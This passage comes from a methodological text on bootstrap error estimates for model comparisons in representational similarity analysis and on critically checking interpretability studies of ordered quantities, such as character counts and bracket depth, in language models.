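Schütt and colleagues correct this by running all three bootstraps. They add the variances from the two single-factor bootstraps, double the sum and subtract the variance from the joint one. Suppose the three parts are 4, 1 and 2, so that the true variance is 7. The single-factor bootstraps give 6 and 3, and the joint one gives 11. The corrected estimate is 2 × (6 + 3) − 11 = 7. (The exact version also adjusts for the numbers of stimuli and subjects.)

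Models with fitted parameters need cross-validation inside every resample, and the random choice of folds adds variance. Averaging over many choices would remove this variance but take too long, so Schütt and colleagues use two choices per resample. If V₁ is the variance of the scores with a single choice and V₂ is the variance after averaging the two, the variance without the effect of the folds is 2V₂ − V₁.

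### How well the bootstrap works

Schütt and colleagues simulated two models that performed equally well across 1,000 stimuli, then ran experiments with smaller samples of those stimuli. One of the models will usually fit a small sample slightly better by chance. In tests that treated only the subjects as random, this chance advantage was statistically significant more often as the number of subjects grew. With 40 subjects, the false-positive rate reached 60 per cent instead of the intended 5. All the bootstrap tests that included stimulus sampling kept the rate below 5 per cent, although the uncorrected joint bootstrap was extremely conservative.

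They then used AlexNet to simulate brain scans. They showed the network random photographs and built artificial voxels, each of which averaged the activations around one place in a layer, with random weights on the features. Each simulated subject had voxels in new places with new weights. The researchers added noise, then tried to identify the layer that had produced the data. They also compared the bootstrap's estimate of uncertainty with the actual variation over 100 repetitions.

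The corrected bootstrap estimated uncertainty accurately with at least 20 subjects and 40 stimuli. Resampling only the stimuli overestimated the uncertainty when there were fewer than about 40 of them, which makes a test too conservative. Resampling only the subjects underestimated it when there were very few subjects, which produces false positives. With the corrected bootstrap, a wrong layer significantly outperformed the true one in only 0.3 per cent of simulations. Scores varied more across stimuli than across subjects, so adding stimuli improved the comparison more than adding subjects. In recordings from mouse visual cortex, the estimates were again accurate with 40 or more stimuli.

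These results don't directly validate the method for training runs, because every simulated subject was a different sampling of the same trained AlexNet. Two separately trained networks may differ in ways that two sets of voxels from one network don't.

### Resampling a tuning-function score

Schütt and colleagues point out that their methods could be adapted to encoding models. They criticise the usual practice of estimating uncertainty for these models from the test set alone, because the result then depends on the particular training set, and another experiment would have had a different one.

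For tuning functions, the analyst therefore has to rebuild the similarity space in every resample.

1. Draw n stimuli with replacement from the original n. If some stimuli are related, draw whole groups, as in a grouped split.
2. Assign the original stimuli to folds and let their copies follow them.
3. Run the cross-validated test on new stimuli as before, with a new map in each round, and compute R².
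4. Repeat the whole procedure, for example 1,000 times, and take the standard deviation of the scores as the standard error.

If the analyst also wants error bars on preferred positions, the maps from different resamples have to be rotated or flipped into agreement first.

The average score across resamples will usually be lower than the original score, because a resample of 100 stimuli contains only about 63 different ones, so each map is built from about 51 instead of 80. The analyst should therefore report the original score and use the resamples only for its standard error. Because Schütt and colleagues tested their method on RDM comparisons, it is also sensible to run the adapted version on simulated data and check that the estimated standard error matches the actual variation between data sets.

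To make a narrower claim, an analyst can keep the map and the tuning functions fixed and resample only a separate set of test stimuli. This shows how well that map would predict other stimuli. Someone repeating the study would want to know how well the whole procedure would work with another set of stimuli, and rebuilding the map shows that.

If a deterministic network was trained only once and the claim concerns only the recorded units, resampling the stimuli is enough. With several runs, the analyst can also resample the runs and correct for counting the stimulus-by-run interaction three times. This interaction exists even without measurement noise, because some stimuli are easy to predict in one run and hard in another. With three runs, the bootstrap variance for runs is on average two-thirds of the correct value, so the analyst has to multiply it by 3/2. With one run, every resample contains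 the same run, so this variance is zero and multiplying it cannot correct it.

The bootstrap is especially useful for comparing two kinds of tuning function. Suppose Gaussian and linear tuning functions both have a standard error of 10 percentage points, mostly because both fail on night scenes. If their scores correlate at 0.95 across resamples, the standard error of the difference is only 3.2 points. It is therefore better to compute the difference within each resample than to compare two separate error bars. Schütt and colleagues consider a test against zero an easy test that most models should pass.

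### Scores for single stimuli

The bootstrap gives an error bar for the overall score but doesn't explain why some stimuli fit better than others. *Representational similarity analysis*, or RSA, usually compares two whole tables of similarities, one from the brain and one from a model, and gives a single number for each participant. *Trial-level RSA* compares the tables row by row. For example, the row for a picture of a tennis ball contains its similarity to every other picture, and the correlation between the brain and model versions of that row is the tennis ball's score.

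These scores go into a *multi-level model*, which has random effects for participants and stimuli and can also include properties of the stimuli, such as how memorable they are. In simulations with 10 to 320 participants, trial-level RSA was more sensitive to real differences between conditions than the usual analysis. It was also more robust in real brain scans. But the rows aren't fully independent, because the similarity between a tennis ball and an apple appears in the rows for both. An unusual response to one picture can therefore affect many scores.

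An analyst can treat tuning functions in the same way by averaging the gain over units for each held-out stimulus. A multi-level model of these averages could show, for example, that the tuning functions predict long sentences less well than short ones. The gains come from fits that share training stimuli, so they aren't fully independent either. But they can reveal a group like the night scenes that a single R² would hide.

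The results depend on which effects the model allows to vary. Frossard and Renaud mention a 2015 study of make-up preferences that its researchers retracted only because their model's structure was too simple, allowing for different baselines but not for different effects of the conditions. If sentence length affects the gain differently in each training run, a model that lets only the baseline vary between runs will likewise make the average effect look too certain.

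### When the sample misses the shape

Resampling can only use stimuli already shown to the network. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* shows why this matters using the earlier example of neurons on a ring, where shifting all the preferred positions changed the map but left the code equally good. The paper proves that such a shift does not affect performance in any task that treats all positions alike, provided the readout shifts too. The shift can affect performance in a task that gives some positions a special role, such as recognising upright images.

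The paper also warns that the choice of test stimuli can hide or exaggerate the effect. In the four-neuron example, a two-dimensional map explains 67 per cent of the variance if the four stimuli lie at the neurons' preferred angles, and 100 per cent if they lie halfway between those angles. With stimuli spread evenly around the ring, the map explains 84 per cent.

A bootstrap over four stimuli at the preferred angles can't reveal the problem, because no resample contains a stimulus between those angles. Testing more training runs on the same four stimuli doesn't help either if the runs have different shifts. The scores would then vary between 67 and 100 per cent, whereas with stimuli all around the ring every run would score 84 per cent.

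The researchers found that such shifts can also occur during training. Both stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, and a penalty on high activity could make codes drift, and the similarities drifted with them. They report the same effects in networks trained on images. If two runs have different maps, an analyst should therefore test more positions along the property before concluding that the networks represent it differently.

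## Checking two studies of ordered quantities in language models

A reader can check a finished analysis by asking five questions in order.

1. What data produced the coordinates?
2. How did the researchers choose the units?
3. What did they hold out?
4. What did they compare the result with?
5. Which stimuli, units and networks does the claim cover?

The first two answers show how much of the result was guaranteed. The reader can then judge whether the held-out data and the comparison account for the guaranteed part. Two recent studies of language models are good practice cases because each describes features tuned to an ordered quantity and draws a map from the same activations.

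### Character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, places line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it must compute how full the current line is. The researchers stripped the line breaks from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at 28 widths between 15 and 150 characters. They labelled each token with its *character count*, the number of characters since the last line break.

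They then ran two analyses that are easy to confuse. In one, they plotted the average activity of sparse features against the character count and found ten features that each respond over a limited range of counts. The features came from a ten-million-feature crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that reads several layers at once. In the other, they averaged the residual stream after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages. Six components captured 95 per cent of the variance, and the averages formed a twisting curve. The ten features alone reproduced this curve closely.

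The first analysis uses the count itself as the coordinate. A short program can compute the count from the text without running the model, and nothing in the method guarantees that any feature will follow it. The second analysis takes its coordinates from the same activations that the features describe.

The 95 per cent is therefore also the average R² that linear tuning functions would reach on this six-dimensional map of the 150 averages. Most of it could come from smoothness, because six components would hold about 91 per cent of the variance in the earlier random-walk example, where responses only drift from one stimulus to the next. The figure also leaves out all variation between tokens with the same count.

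The match between the ten features and the curve is also partly guaranteed. A crosscoder is trained to make its features add up to the activations, so at each count the features' average contributions must add up to roughly the average activation. The features that vary most with the count account for most of the change in that average, and the researchers picked features of this kind. But this did not guarantee that ten features out of ten million would be enough to match the curve.

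### Could selection have produced the ten features?

Gurnee and colleagues chose the ten features for their smooth profiles and large variance across counts, and then plotted those profiles. With ten million candidates, a reader should ask how many smooth hills would turn up by chance. If a feature's averages in *b* bins are independent random numbers, the probability that they rise to a single peak and then fall is

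2ᵇ⁻¹ / b!.

With ten bins, the probability is about 1 in 7,000, so about 1,400 of ten million random features would qualify. With 20 bins, the expected number is 0.000002. So chance can't explain ten smooth profiles over 150 counts unless the bins were very wide. Selection may still make the tuning look cleaner than it is in most features that respond to the count.

A smooth profile could also come from a variable related to the count, such as document width. Tokens with a count of 10 come from documents of every width, but tokens with a count of 148 come only from documents wrapped at 150. The average activation of a feature that responds to wide documents would therefore rise with the count. The paper's appendix shows that width affects some features. Of three features that respond between roughly 20 and 45 characters, one is active at all widths, one responds more in wide documents, and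 one responds more near the end of the line.

*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (T-Tech, 2026), a reproduction in open models, avoids this problem by wrapping all of its 1,000 documents at 150 characters. In each of three models, the peaks of the 20 features that varied most with position covered almost the whole range. But with a single width, the characters used and the characters left in a line always add up to about 150, so a feature tuned to one count is also tuned to the other. The original study varied the width, so it can separate the two counts.

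### Held-out text and the wavy similarities

A linear probe that predicts the count from the activations after layer 1 has an R² of 0.985. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, its typical error would be about five characters. Gurnee and colleagues don't mention separate test documents for the probe, the feature profiles or the curve in either the main text or the appendix. In the appendix, they do compare three dictionaries of different sizes and find features with similar profiles in each. This is evidence that the features don't depend on one particular dictionary, but it is a test on new text only if the documents were also new.

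The missing split matters less if the researchers fitted the probe to millions of tokens rather than a few thousand. T-Tech reports peak R² values from 0.36 in GPT-2 to 0.87 in Gemma-2-9B, also without mentioning held-out text. These numbers would be easier to compare if both studies had scored their probes on held-out documents.

Gurnee and colleagues supply a good null comparison for the shape of the curve. The similarity between the average activations for two counts falls as the counts move apart, becomes negative, and then becomes positive again. They call this *ringing* and reproduce it without any counting, by starting with points on a circle that are each similar only to their neighbours and keeping the five largest components.

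The months example gives a similar result. After centring, any two months at least two months apart have an inner product of −0.33. Keeping only the first four components changes the values at distances of two to six months to 0.06, −0.50, −0.56, −0.29 and −0.12. The similarity now dips and partly recovers with distance, although no unit responds in this way.

We would therefore expect ringing from a network that packs many values into a few dimensions while representing neighbouring values similarly, so ringing isn't separate evidence that the network counts. Gurnee and colleagues also replaced the principal components with ordinary waves, which explained at most 10 per cent less variance than the same number of principal components.

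The length of the waves may depend on the range the analyst chose. T-Tech measured how quickly the average activations turn around the origin of the first two components. A full turn took about 155 positions in Llama3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, close to the line width of 150. Slow waves would stretch to fit any range, so a test with longer lines is needed to show whether this period is a property of the models. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) comes close to such a test by comparing activations with a fixed helix and extending the counts from 150 to 300. Over the extended range, the alignment drops sharply to between 0.18 and 0.34 in a model and two retrained versions of it. The helix may have fitted only the original range, or the models may track the count less accurately on very long lines.

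### What the interventions add

As with the circle of months, even a perfect fit couldn't show that the model uses the count, so Gurnee and colleagues also intervened. They first set the leading components of the 150 averages to zero in one early layer, which greatly worsened the model's predictions only when the next token was a line break. As a control, they removed a random subspace of the same size. This control is weak because a few random directions out of thousands hold very little of the variance. A stronger one would remove directions with equally large variance that separate some other property, such as the topic. However, general damage should have worsened the other predictions too, so the contrast between line breaks and other tokens makes up for much of this weakness.

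The researchers then edited the model's representation of the character count. In one prompt, the last line had 42 characters and the next word was too long to fit. They subtracted the average activation for 42 characters and added the average for another count, in three neighbouring layers and at the last two tokens. This changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when they restricted the edit to the six-dimensional subspace.

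The swap avoids the circularity of the fit because its outcome, the probability of a line break, was not used to draw the curve. If the model had not used the subspace, the swap would have had no effect, however well any tuning function fitted.

A third experiment tested a prediction about the mechanism. Some of the attention heads that help with counting normally attend to the previous line break, but in records of code changes they attend to the string "@@" instead. Inserting this string into the prompt, without changing the length of the line, disrupted the model's prediction of a line break. The researchers also tried 180 other two-character strings, most of which had a moderate effect. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction mostly resembled code or separators. Strings that the counting heads attended to more tended to disrupt the prediction more.

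Together, these experiments are strong evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku holds the character count in a small early subspace and uses it to break lines. The evidence for a continuous curve is weaker. The swap inserted only averages that had been used to draw the curve, so a set of 150 separate points would have passed the same test. It also used only one prompt, so it provides little evidence about variation across texts.

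The most useful further test would be to draw the curve without counts 60 to 80, estimate the missing points from the rest of the curve, and swap them into several hundred new passages of different widths. If the model then breaks lines as though they contained 60 to 80 characters, the curve predicts the model's behaviour at counts that weren't used to draw it.

### Four ordinal tasks in open models

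In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for similar curves in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. Their four tasks concern the nesting depth of brackets, the indentation of Python code, positions in a table, and the order of magnitude of numbers. As in the study of line breaks, the values come from the text, while the map comes from PCA on the average activation for each value.

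The number of values limits the map before any model is involved, since PCA on *v* averages gives at most *v* − 1 components.

| Quantity | Values | Most components possible | Components for 90% of variance | Best test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 11 | 10 | 1 | 53–57% |
| Table column | 9 | 8 | 1 | 98–100% |
| Indentation | 6 | 5 | 2–3 | 94–95% |
| Table row | 15 | 14 | 1–4 | 75–82% |
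| Size of number | 9 | 8 | 4–5 | R² 0.54–0.69 |

The map for indentation uses two or three of a possible five components, which is about the same fraction as the four or five of eight used by the map for numbers. Bassi and Tomar nevertheless contrast the two, describing the first as three-dimensional and the second as diffuse and high-dimensional. The character counts are compressed much more strongly, into six of a possible 149 components.

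This study does report scores on held-out tokens, and they show that the probes overfit. The researchers trained each probe on 4,000 tokens and tested it on 1,000. For bracket depth, accuracy was at least 99 per cent in training and 53 to 57 per cent in the test. For numbers, R² fell from above 0.93 in training to between 0.54 and 0.69 in the test, and in one deeper layer of Gemma-2-9B the test R² was −2.92.

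The training scores provide almost no evidence, for the same reason as in the earlier example of 100 patterns and 100 voxels. Activations in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 dimensions, so a probe could score close to 100 per cent on 4,000 training tokens even if the depth labels were random.

The test scores are real evidence, although each is the best over several layers, and the paper doesn't mention keeping tokens from one document together. Choosing the best of 26 equally good layers would add at most about 3 percentage points on average to a bracket score based on 1,000 tokens. The score of 53 per cent is clearly better than the 9 per cent expected from guessing evenly among 11 depths. A more demanding baseline would guess the depth from the bracket token alone.

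Bassi and Tomar suspect that the probes relied on the tokens, and that this shortcut failed on the test data. They also explain the simple map by saying that the token determines the depth. These explanations are hard to reconcile, because if the token determined the depth, the probes should also have done well on new tokens. The second explanation also fails for a row of three opening brackets, where the same character occurs at depths 1, 2 and 3 and the model has to use the earlier brackets to tell them apart.

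### How many features are selective?

For the two Gemma models, Bassi and Tomar also ranked sparse-autoencoder features by how much their average activity varied between values and took the top 20. They called a feature selective if its peak was more than three times its mean. For bracket depth, 15 of the 20 features were selective in the best layer of Gemma-2-2B and nine were in the best layer of Gemma-2-9B.

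The ranking favours features with high peaks, so these counts describe the chosen 20, not the whole dictionary. They also don't show that the features tile the range. A feature that is active only at depth 0 has a peak 11 times its mean over the 11 depths, and 20 such features would give a perfect score without distinguishing depth 3 from depth 7. The three features that the paper plots all peak at an end of the range. One detects depth 0, one rises steadily and one peaks at the greatest depth.

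The threshold is also stricter for quantities with fewer values. A feature that responds equally to only two of the six indentation levels has a peak-to-mean ratio of exactly 3 and fails, while one that responds equally to only four of the 15 table rows has a ratio of 3.75 and passes.

To deal with both problems, the analyst could choose the features using half of the documents, then use the other half to count how many of those features peak at each value. Repeating the whole procedure with shuffled depth labels would show how many selective features the ranking produces by itself.

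### When one average makes the map

Bassi and Tomar describe the bracket map as a one-dimensional *manifold* (a smooth curve) because the first component holds more than 90 per cent of the variance. But in their plot of similarities in Gemma-2-2B, the average for depth 0 points in a distinct direction, while the averages for depths 2 to 10 are almost identical. The first component may therefore mostly separate depth 0 from the greater depths. In the caption, they interpret this pattern as confirming a one-dimensional manifold "with one outlier at depth 0".

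A single outlying average can produce a dominant first component even when the others are in no particular order. Suppose four depths have these averages on two units.

| Depth | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

After centring, the squares add up to 75 for unit 1 and 2 for unit 2. The first component therefore holds 75/77, or 97 per cent, of the variance. It separates depth 0 from the others but gives depths 1, 2 and 3 the same coordinate. The second component distinguishes those three depths, but in the wrong order.

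With 11 depths, the first component's share exceeds 90 per cent once depth 0 is about ten times as far from the centre of the other averages as they typically are, whatever order the others are in. In the paper's results for Qwen3-4B, the share reaches 95 per cent in one layer even for the size of numbers, where Bassi and Tomar found no clear order.

Very large activations at a few tokens are one possible cause. In many language models, the first token of a text has far larger activations than the rest, and it is also likely to have depth 0, indentation 0 and row 0. If the researchers included such tokens, one average could have shifted a long way. The plotted similarities don't rule out order among depths 2 to 10, though, because a large component shared by all the averages can hide small but regular differences.

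An outlier can also inflate a measure of order. Bassi and Tomar report that the attention heads in Qwen3-4B that most rearrange the indentation map preserve its order, with rank correlations of at least 0.77. But there are only six levels, and if level 0 is at one end because it is an outlier and the other five are in random order, the rank correlation is still at least 0.77 in 17.5 per cent of cases. The heads also all start from the same six averages, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

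### Patching that a probe scores

Bassi and Tomar intervened on the activations by replacing a token's position along the three leading directions of each map with that of a token with a different value. For bracket depth in Gemma-2-2B, this lowered the probe's accuracy by 34.2 percentage points from 49.6 per cent, compared with 0.2 points for three random directions. Across the three models, accuracy fell by 26 to 83 points for brackets, indentation and table positions.

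The method itself produces much of this drop. The averages for different values differ most along the leading directions, and a linear probe distinguishes values largely by such differences. Giving a token another value's position along these directions will therefore usually make the probe predict the wrong value, even if the model never uses them. Bassi and Tomar acknowledge that the test shows where the information is concentrated, not whether it affects the model's output text. They also cite a warning that replacing part of an activation can activate parallel pathways.

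The study shows that linear probes can recover all of these quantities to some extent on new tokens, and very accurately for table columns and indentation. It doesn't yet show that bracket depths fall in order along a line. The most useful further test would leave out depth 0, use the same bracket token at all the remaining depths, and draw the map from half of the documents. If depths 1 to 10 then fall in order in the other half, the line isn't just the result of one outlying average.

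### Steering between averages

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, tested behaviour for a wider range of concepts. They recorded activations in Llama-3.1-8B for prompts about concepts such as temperatures, ages, years, colours and weekdays, and drew a PCA map for each concept. They divided each concept's range into five to ten parts, averaged the activations in each part, and gradually moved the activations for one base prompt from each average to the next. The probabilities of words such as "cold", "warm" and "hot" changed smoothly.

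The smoothness alone is weak evidence for a curve, because a network's output probabilities normally change gradually when its activations do. The averages also steer the model towards fitting words, which is more informative because those words weren't used to draw the map. The description of the experiment gives one base prompt per concept and no control direction. Bhalla and colleagues held out text to check how well their sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations, and they used a separate artificial dataset whose true curves they knew. Neither check tests the map on temperatures or years that were left out of it.

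Their main finding about features is less vulnerable to double dipping. They added sparse-autoencoder features one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance, and measured how well the chosen features reproduced a concept's map. The score kept rising well after the number of features exceeded the number of dimensions the map needs, so no small group of features seemed to capture it. Scoring features on the data used to choose them would normally make small groups look better than they are, but here they still seemed inadequate. However, a step-by-step search can miss the best small group.

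The tuning curves for years show that we can't assume a bell shape. Many features responded to the last digit, so they became active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. A Gaussian with one preferred year would describe a last-digit feature badly, even though the feature's activity depends strongly on the year.

The best next step for this study would be to compare two routes between the same endpoints, using many base prompts. One route would follow the averages from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday, and the other would cut straight across the ring from Monday to Thursday. If the model relies on the ring itself, its prediction of the day should be less certain halfway along the straight route than at the matching point on the curved one.
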